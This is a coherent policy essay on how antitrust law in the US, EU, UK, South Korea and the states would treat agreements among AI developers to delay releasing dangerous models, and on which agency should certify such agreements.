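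Woodward's main argument is constitutional. In September he said it would be "blatantly unconstitutional" for the department's leaders merely to defer to unelected officials, according to Law360's *DOJ Official Says Political Appointees Play Antitrust Role*. *Slaughter* strengthens that argument. Slater and her deputies were political appointees too, and no law gave them the final word over their superiors. But most of his critics are asking why he decided as he did, rather than who had the authority to decide.

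The department also defended the settlement at a March hearing in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2026), where one of its lawyers called the states' challenge a "political diversion" and said the only legal question was the settlement's effect on competition. Pitts largely agreed with that limit on his review. HPE said it went to senior officials because the Division kept changing its mind and ignored the merger's benefits for national security. The first complaint had some basis, since HPE's chief operating officer left an April meeting believing that Assefi had agreed to settle.

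Another possible defense is that Woodward is lenient with everyone. *Merger Suits Stall Under DOJ Boss Who Opposes Blocking Deals* (Sisco and Nylen, 2026) describes a general reluctance to stop mergers. If HPE would have got the same terms without lobbyists, it benefited from a policy rather than a favor, though it evidently thought the lobbyists were worth hiring.

Earlier presidents also steered enforcement, and Nixon wasn't the only one to do it for political reasons. The biographer Robert Caro describes how Lyndon Johnson held up a merger of two Houston banks until the president of the *Houston Chronicle* promised in writing that the paper would support him. This is the example closest to certification, because Johnson was trading an approval. It is also a reason to doubt that the problem will end with the present administration.

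Defenders of the older system say the country had since learned from its mistakes. *2026 ABA Antitrust Spring Meeting* (2026), a speech from the Colorado Attorney General's Office, which joined other states in fighting the HPE settlement, credits Edward Levi with rebuilding the Justice Department's integrity after Watergate, when he took over the department in 1975. Levi's reforms depended heavily on custom, which a later president can ignore.

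### Reasons, criteria and deadlines

Congress could require the certifier to publish its reasons. A rejected developer could then compare its case with those of approved rivals, and an official would find it harder to treat identical test results differently. But officials can publish reasons that aren't the real ones. In the HPE case, the government stated that the only alternative it had considered was a full trial, although its own lawyers had proposed much larger asset sales. Congress should also require the certifier to publish the staff's original recommendation and a log of every outside contact, including those with the White House. The certifier could leave out any secret evidence.

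Fixed criteria leave less to trade, because a certifier that has to apply them can't add a demand for an investment plan. Deadlines stop an official from punishing a developer by delaying its application indefinitely. Neither prevents a biased reading of the evidence. If an application is approved automatically when the deadline passes, a certifier could also do a favor for a friend by not acting on it. Congress could reduce that risk by giving automatic approvals weaker protection, such as limiting liability to actual damages, and by requiring public notice that nobody had made a decision.

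### What a court could stop

The Tunney Act covers only settlements of the Justice Department's civil antitrust cases, so it does not cover decisions not to sue, FTC orders or business review letters. Daily Journal's *HPE-Juniper ruling raises questions about future of Tunney Act* (2026) reports that legal experts are asking whether the act still has any force.

A similar review would work better for certificates than it did for HPE. Pitts had little leverage because the government could drop its lawsuit and leave the merger in place. If a judge threw out a certificate, ordinary antitrust law would apply to the developers' agreement, whatever the president wanted, and customers and states could sue.

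Judicial review would be slow. Pitts ruled more than 13 months after the parties filed the settlement, and the comment period alone would use up a 60-day hold. Congress could let a short delay begin at once and have a judge review the certificate afterwards. Companies would have full protection if they had applied honestly and disclosed their contacts, but would lose it if they had hidden their lobbying. HPE faced no penalty for that kind of omission.

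The judge would also need permission to consider how the officials reached their decision, which Pitts could do only so far as it affected the settlement's adequacy. Someone has to investigate, and a certificate that barred states from taking part would exclude the people who found most of the evidence about HPE. Primack (2026), in *DOJ pushes back against state antitrust enforcement*, calls state attorneys general the country's top antitrust enforcers and reports that the Justice Department is unhappy about it.

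Review of approvals does not help a developer whose application the certifier denied for political reasons. The developer would need a separate right to appeal the denial, and an order to reconsider the application may come too late to be useful.

### A congressional veto

Congress can't cancel a certificate by a vote of one or both chambers alone. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *INS v. Chadha* (1983), it would have to pass a law, which the president could veto. Congress would therefore usually need a two-thirds vote in each chamber to undo a favor the president wanted to protect.

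Requiring a congressional vote for any renewal beyond, say, six months would be more useful. The president couldn't extend a favor alone, and the officials would have to explain a long delay to both parties. But legislators also have friends and donors they might favor, and Congress might fail to renew a delay that was still needed. Like court review of approvals, a vote wouldn't help a company that never got a certificate.

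### An exemption that needs no approval

If developers can claim an exemption themselves, officials have no certificate to trade for political favor. Under the Schiff–Banks bill, a developer that had criticized the president and one that had donated to him would file the same notice and could start the same day. A judge would decide any challenge the Attorney General brought against the critic's agreement, and customers could still sue over the donor's agreement if the Attorney General ignored it.

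The department could still show favoritism in choosing which groups to challenge. The notices are secret, so outsiders couldn't easily see that it had sued one group and left a similar one alone. The two earlier amendments would have allowed much more favoritism, because they let an official take the protection away. The July bill limits favoritism, but it does so by letting cartels start without review.

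A certifier could demand the most political favors in exchange for exempting coordinated delays. If Congress appoints a certifier for these delays, it should leave that certifier as little room to bargain as possible.

### Telling the agencies apart

None of the candidates is independent, but they differ in how many people would have to agree to a favor and in how much else the agency could trade. At the Justice Department, one superior can overrule the Antitrust Division. At the FTC, a majority of the commissioners would have to agree, which is a weak check while the minority party's seats are empty. Of the existing agencies, Commerce and the Pentagon have the most to offer an applicant or threaten it with, because Commerce controls exports and the Pentagon buys AI. An AI regulator that licensed every large model would have at least as much. On structure alone, a fully staffed FTC looks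 somewhat better than the others, though Omnicom shows that the commission's procedures don't keep politics out of its orders.

Tariff exclusions under the first Trump administration offer some evidence about whether exemptions would be traded for political favor. Importers could apply for exclusions from tariffs on Chinese goods. *The Political Economy of Tariff Exemption Grants*, by Veljko Fotak and colleagues, found that companies that had supported Republicans were more likely to get them, and companies that had supported Democrats were less likely. The Commerce Department ran a separate process for steel and aluminum, and its inspector general warned in 2019 that some officials' communications suggested improper influence. Both programs involved thousands of small decisions, so they are an imperfect guide to a few large ones, but they show that the concern about case-by-case exemptions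 is realistic.

At first, there would be too few AI certificates for a similar study. Investigators could instead look at how each agency handles merger settlements, export licenses and other approvals. They would record what the career staff recommended, what the leaders decided, and whom the company had hired in between. If reversals were common but unrelated to lobbyists and donations, they would reflect ordinary disagreement between the leaders and their staff. If well-connected companies won far more reversals than others with equally strong cases, that agency should not be the certifier. The staff recommendations are mostly confidential, but the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, could request them from all the agencies and publish the totals without naming companies.

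## Foreign and state law that a federal certificate may not reach

A federal certificate would change only American law. Congress can require American courts to respect a 60-day hold, but three developers that hold a model back everywhere also keep it from customers in Paris, London and Seoul, where authorities don't have to accept an American certificate. Felstead notes that developers already worry about competition regulators both at home and abroad. State law is a smaller problem because Congress can override it.

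### How foreign competition law reaches American agreements

Most large economies apply their competition law to agreements made abroad if these affect their own markets.

| Jurisdiction | When its law covers an agreement made in the United States | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | The companies carry it out in the EU, or it has foreseeable, immediate and substantial effects there | 10% of worldwide sales in the previous business year |
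| United Kingdom | The companies carry it out in the UK, or it is likely to have foreseeable, immediate and substantial effects there | 10% of worldwide sales |
| South Korea | It has direct, significant and reasonably foreseeable effects on the Korean market | 20% of the related sales, under a 2021 reform |

The European and British limits on fines are much more threatening than the Korean one because they are based on a company's worldwide sales. Google's parent, Alphabet, had sales of about $350 billion in 2024, so its maximum fine would have been around $35 billion. Actual fines are usually far below the limit. European customers could also sue for their losses, and in Britain one person can sue on behalf of all affected customers who don't opt out.

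European officials do act against American companies over AI. On June 9, 2026, the European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, ordered Meta to restore free access to WhatsApp for rival AI assistants, according to Hausfeld's *Reaching tipping point*. Even this interim order came almost eight months after Meta changed its terms. The Commission probably couldn't stop a 60-day hold before it ended, but it could fine the developers years later.

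Developers could try to avoid foreign law by withholding the models only in the United States. That would defeat the purpose, since someone who wanted to attack an American hospital could use a European account.

China's competition law also covers foreign agreements that restrict competition in China. Few American developers sell their models there, but the law might matter for information sharing. If American companies compared evidence of distillation and then cut off the same Chinese customers, China could call that a boycott. China's competition regulator began investigating Google in February 2025, on the day new American tariffs took effect, so it may not need a very strong case to act.

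### The wood pulp exporters

American companies have tried to use an antitrust exemption as a defense in Europe. In 1952, American wood pulp producers registered an export association under the Webb–Pomerene Act, the 1918 law that lets exporters agree on foreign prices. The association's members included Weyerhaeuser, Georgia-Pacific and Scott Paper.

The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 19 December 1984* (1984) describes how the association worked. Members met from time to time and agreed unanimously on prices for most export markets. Each then announced those prices, or higher ones, to its own customers. A member could later charge less, but had to tell the association's manager before quoting the lower price. Members also agreed not to tell customers that the association had set the prices.

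The Commission began investigating in 1977 and concluded that the Americans had also coordinated with Canadian, Finnish and Swedish producers. The companies it accused supplied about 60% of this type of pulp used in the European Economic Community, the EU's predecessor. In 1984 the Commission fined 36 producers and associations between 50,000 and 500,000 ECU each (the ECU was a forerunner of the euro).

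The producers argued that the Community had no authority over agreements made outside its territory. The Americans added that the Commission was interfering with their government's policy, because Congress had passed the Webb–Pomerene Act to promote exports.

The European Court of Justice rejected both arguments in *Ahlström v Commission* (1988), usually called the *Wood Pulp* judgment. The Court distinguished making a price agreement from carrying it out, and reasoned that if only the place where it was made counted, companies could escape the law by meeting somewhere else. The producers had carried out their agreement in the Community by selling there at coordinated prices, and it didn't matter whether they had offices there.

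The Americans also invoked a supposed rule of international law that a country should hold back if its orders contradict another country's. The court didn't decide whether that rule exists, because it found no contradiction. The Webb–Pomerene Act "merely exempts" export cartels from American antitrust law and doesn't require anyone to form one, so the producers could have obeyed both governments by setting their prices separately. The court also noted that the American authorities raised no objection about a conflict of jurisdiction when the Commission consulted them.

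The association itself escaped liability because the court found that it had played no role separate from its members' in carrying out the agreement. The European Court of Justice decided the members' case in a second judgment, *A. Ahlström Osakeyhtiö and others v Commission of the European Communities* (1993). The court rejected most of the case because similar prices don't prove coordination if there is another plausible explanation. But it upheld the findings that the American members had coordinated their announced prices and exchanged price data through the association.

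They paid no fine for this because the Commission accepted that they didn't know their conduct was illegal in Europe, as it had never acted against a Webb–Pomerene association before. It said it was making this allowance "on this occasion". AI developers couldn't expect the same allowance, because the case is nearly 40 years old and any competent competition lawyer would warn them about it.

### What a certified agreement would face in Europe

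A certificate for a 60-day hold would have the same weakness as the exporters' exemption. It would permit the developers to wait together, but any of them could refuse to sign the agreement, or could release its model on day 10, without breaking American law. A European court would therefore find no conflict between American and European law, however carefully the certifier had reviewed the agreement.

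In *Intel v Commission* (2017), the European Court of Justice accepted that foreseeable, immediate and substantial effects in the EU are enough for EU competition law to apply. This leaves developers little room to argue that they differ from the pulp producers, who sold at agreed prices in Europe, because developers would be selling nothing new there. The 1988 judgment had left some room for that argument.

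The United States would have weak grounds to complain, because its own courts follow a similar rule. In *Hartford Fire Insurance v. California* (1993), London reinsurers argued that British law allowed the conduct for which American plaintiffs were suing them. The Supreme Court found no conflict between British and American law, since British law didn't require that conduct. In a 2014 case about air cargo fuel surcharges, South Korea's Supreme Court similarly held that conduct doesn't escape Korean law merely because a foreign law allows it.

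The developers could still win in Europe by defending the agreement on its merits. EU law allows an agreement that restricts competition if it improves production or promotes technical progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, goes no further than necessary and doesn't eliminate competition. They have a better chance there than under American law, which doesn't let safety excuse a loss of competition.

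The Commission has recently shown some flexibility about such benefits. In 2025 it gave a favorable opinion on an agreement among French wine producers that aimed partly to reduce pesticide use. According to Wolters Kluwer's *Main Developments in Competition Law and Policy 2025*, the opinion reflects a more flexible approach to environmental benefits. The opinion is only a modest precedent for AI, because farmers have their own exemption for sustainability agreements and the Commission found that the wine agreement wouldn't raise prices appreciably.

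For the 60-day hold, the requirement about consumers would be the hardest to meet. The Commission's guidelines on sustainability agreements accept benefits to society in general, but only if the people who benefit overlap substantially with the customers who are harmed. The developers could argue that most subscribers to an AI service might need a hospital one day. That argument would be weaker for a business in Milan that waited two months for a better model while hospitals in Ohio were being repaired.

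Joint safety testing should have less trouble. Felstead quotes an EU regulation stating that research cooperation is most likely to bring progress when the partners have complementary skills. The regulation automatically exempts many research agreements, but competitors generally qualify only if their combined market share is 25% or less. The largest developers might exceed that limit and have to justify their agreement on its own merits.

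### Why an order protects companies better

Companies have a much stronger defense, called government compulsion, if a government left them no choice. The European Court of Justice held in *Commission and France v Ladbroke Racing* (1997) that EU competition rules cover only what companies do on their own initiative. If national law requires the conduct, or leaves no room to compete, the companies haven't broken the rules.

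American courts may also excuse conduct that a foreign government required, but a long dispute over vitamin C shows how uncertain this defense can be. In 2005 American buyers sued Chinese manufacturers for fixing export prices. China's commerce ministry told the court that it had required the companies to coordinate, but the trial judge wasn't persuaded. A jury found against the companies, and the award was about $147 million after trebling. The Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that judges should give a foreign government's account of its own law respectful consideration but don't have to accept it. An appeals court dismissed the case in 2021 on the ground that Chinese law had required the companies to fix prices.

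An American order to delay a model should therefore protect developers in Europe better than a certificate would. Suppose the Commerce Department used its export controls to bar three developers from supplying their new models to foreigners for 60 days. EU law doesn't normally force a company to release a new product, so the developers could obey the order and tell the Commission they had no choice.

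The protection would be incomplete. *Ladbroke* concerned French law, and it is less certain that a European court would treat a foreign government's order the same way. The order's wording would also matter. If it stopped only American releases, holding the models back in Europe would still be the developers' own decision. If it required a 60-day delay and they agreed to 90, they would be responsible for the last 30 days. Exchanging launch plans would also be their own decision unless the order required it.

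Developers that had agreed on a delay before asking for the order would be in a worse position, because the Commission could still investigate that agreement even if the order protected them from the day it took effect. A telephone call from the White House, even a firm one, would give them very little to support a defense in court.

The proposals in Congress would have very different effects abroad. An agreement under section 708 of the Defense Production Act is officially voluntary, which could hurt the companies' defense in a European court. A refusal to approve a model under Schiff's MONITOR Act would be compulsory, but perhaps only for releases in the United States. CAISI's power under the SAFE AI Act to limit how fast capabilities grow would help most, because developers can't sell a model anywhere if they aren't allowed to train it.

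EU rules can also reduce the need for an agreement. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*, points out that much of what Amodei requested became law in Europe in August 2025. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report incidents. Each developer must do this whatever its rivals do, so developers don't need an agreement to comply. But the act doesn't require them to wait for one another.

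### What European officials have said

European officials have sent mixed signals about slowing AI down. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen called in September 2026 for pacing the most advanced models, according to Euronews' *Von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models* (2026). It would be awkward for her Commission to fine companies for pacing them. The same month, Law360 reported that the EU's antitrust chief had said that competition in AI mitigates risk, which sounds closer to Ferguson's view than to Amodei's.

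A developer cannot tell from either comment whether a particular agreement is legal. As of early December 2026, neither the Commission nor the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) appears to have published a policy on AI safety agreements. In July 2024 both joined the Justice Department and the FTC in a statement on protecting competition in AI. All four also reaffirmed that each makes its own sovereign decisions, according to Agence Europe's *European, British and American authorities are adopting a common position*.

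The CMA could adapt a policy it has had since 2023 for joint environmental projects. Companies planning one can ask it for informal advice, and it doesn't expect to fine them if they discussed the project openly and the CMA raised no concerns. The Commission can also issue guidance letters on new questions. Developers preparing a standing agreement, with test results that trigger a delay, would have time to use both, but developers who had just discovered that a model was dangerous probably wouldn't.

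A large European fine seems unlikely for a short delay backed by alarming test results. It would be much more likely for a limit on training that lasted years, particularly if European developers complained that the American leaders were protecting themselves.

### Which certifier would help most abroad

An American certificate wouldn't bind a foreign authority, but the authority could treat it as evidence. The authority would want to know whether the danger was real and whether the companies needed an agreement to reduce it, so the certifier's reasons would matter more than the certification itself.

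The Justice Department and the FTC are best placed to explain the need for an agreement. They have had a cooperation agreement with the Commission since 1991 and work closely with the CMA, and their foreign counterparts understand how they analyze competition. If the Antitrust Division found that no milder measure would work, the Commission would recognize that question as one it also asks. The American agencies would usually need the developers' permission to share confidential documents, but developers seeking approval would have strong reason to give it.

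A foreign authority would normally consult the Antitrust Division's officials before acting. In the Wood Pulp case, the American government could have objected but did not. If Commerce certified a delay that the Division disliked, the Division might likewise not object when the European Commission consulted it. Congress could require the Division to inform foreign authorities about every certificate and explain why the United States had approved the agreement.

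CAISI could help more with evidence of the danger. It belongs to an international network of government AI institutes whose members include the EU, the UK, Japan and South Korea. Its predecessor and the UK's institute tested models together in 2024. If British testers repeated an American experiment and also found that beginners could break into a hospital network, the CMA would have evidence from its own government. The AI institutes don't enforce competition law, though, and their cooperation doesn't bind the authorities that do.

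A national security body would be the least useful certifier abroad. It might be able to share classified evidence with British intelligence, but that wouldn't help a developer answer questions from competition officials in Brussels. Developers couldn't show a secret certificate to anyone without clearance, so they would look like competitors who had all stopped selling at once without explanation.

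The Schiff–Banks bill would leave the developers only slightly better off. The limits on notices in the U.S. Senate text would probably prevent the Justice Department from confirming to the Commission what the developers had filed. The bill doesn't appear to stop the developers from showing their own copies. But the notice would contain only their description of the danger, with no official finding that it was real. It would also be as awkward an admission abroad as at home.

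### State antitrust law

Congress can protect developers from state antitrust suits, but the Schiff–Banks bill may not protect them fully. It borrows its definition of antitrust law from the 2015 cybersecurity act (*6 U.S.C. § 1501*, 2021), which includes state antitrust laws only so far as they are "consistent" with federal antitrust law. On a narrow reading, a state law that went further than the Sherman Act wouldn't be consistent with it, so the exemption wouldn't apply. Developers could then be exempt from federal antitrust law but still liable under California's.

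The sponsors seem to have noticed the problem, because they added a sentence treating state laws as consistent "to the extent they do not conflict". A stricter state law usually doesn't conflict with a federal one, since a company can obey both by meeting the stricter standard. So the exemption would probably cover most state antitrust laws. A state law that did conflict would fall outside the definition, but federal law would normally override it anyway.

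Congress could write this more simply by borrowing from an older railroad statute, reproduced by the reference site CustomsMobile, that defines antitrust law to include "the antitrust laws of any State", with no test of consistency. Developers would then not have to argue about what "consistent" means. As with section 708, neither version would clearly stop claims under state consumer protection law.

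Clear wording matters more as states widen their antitrust laws. California's main antitrust statute has traditionally covered combinations of two or more parties. A 2026 proposal, the Compete Act, would extend it to a company acting alone, PYMNTS reports. A judge seems very unlikely to punish a developer for holding back its own unsafe model, but plaintiffs would have broader grounds to sue than they have under section 1 of the Sherman Act.

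Some state attorneys general also oppose carve-outs for particular industries, according to Wiley Rein's *State Attorneys General Signal Enforcement Priorities for Competitor Collaborations* (2026). When the Justice Department and the FTC asked in 2026 for views on new collaboration guidelines, the attorneys general of 11 states and the District of Columbia sent a joint comment. They accepted that collaboration between competitors can be beneficial but preferred to judge each agreement on its facts under the rule of reason. The states included California, where Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have their headquarters, as well as New York, Tennessee and Virginia.

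The attorneys general also opposed automatic protection for exchanges of information, even if the data are old or combined, or pass through an intermediary. They consider the use of an intermediary relevant to whether an exchange is legal, but not decisive. That could matter for the Frontier Model Forum, which runs an exchange for its members, and for any pause organized through an outside auditor. The attorneys general would also want companies to show that a restriction was reasonably necessary to a legitimate joint project, not merely attached to one.

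The comment is only indirect evidence of how they would treat a certified delay, because they were advising federal agencies on general guidelines and wrote before Amodei's September essay made AI slowdowns a public issue. A certifier that judged each agreement on its facts would meet part of their objection. They would probably still object to losing their right to sue, and after the Hewlett Packard Enterprise case they could argue that federal officials need oversight.

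If Congress overrode state antitrust law for certified agreements, it could give state attorneys general the right to see and comment on each application before the certifier decided. A few days to comment would be enough for an agreement to a short delay, since they could comment more fully if the developers asked to renew it.
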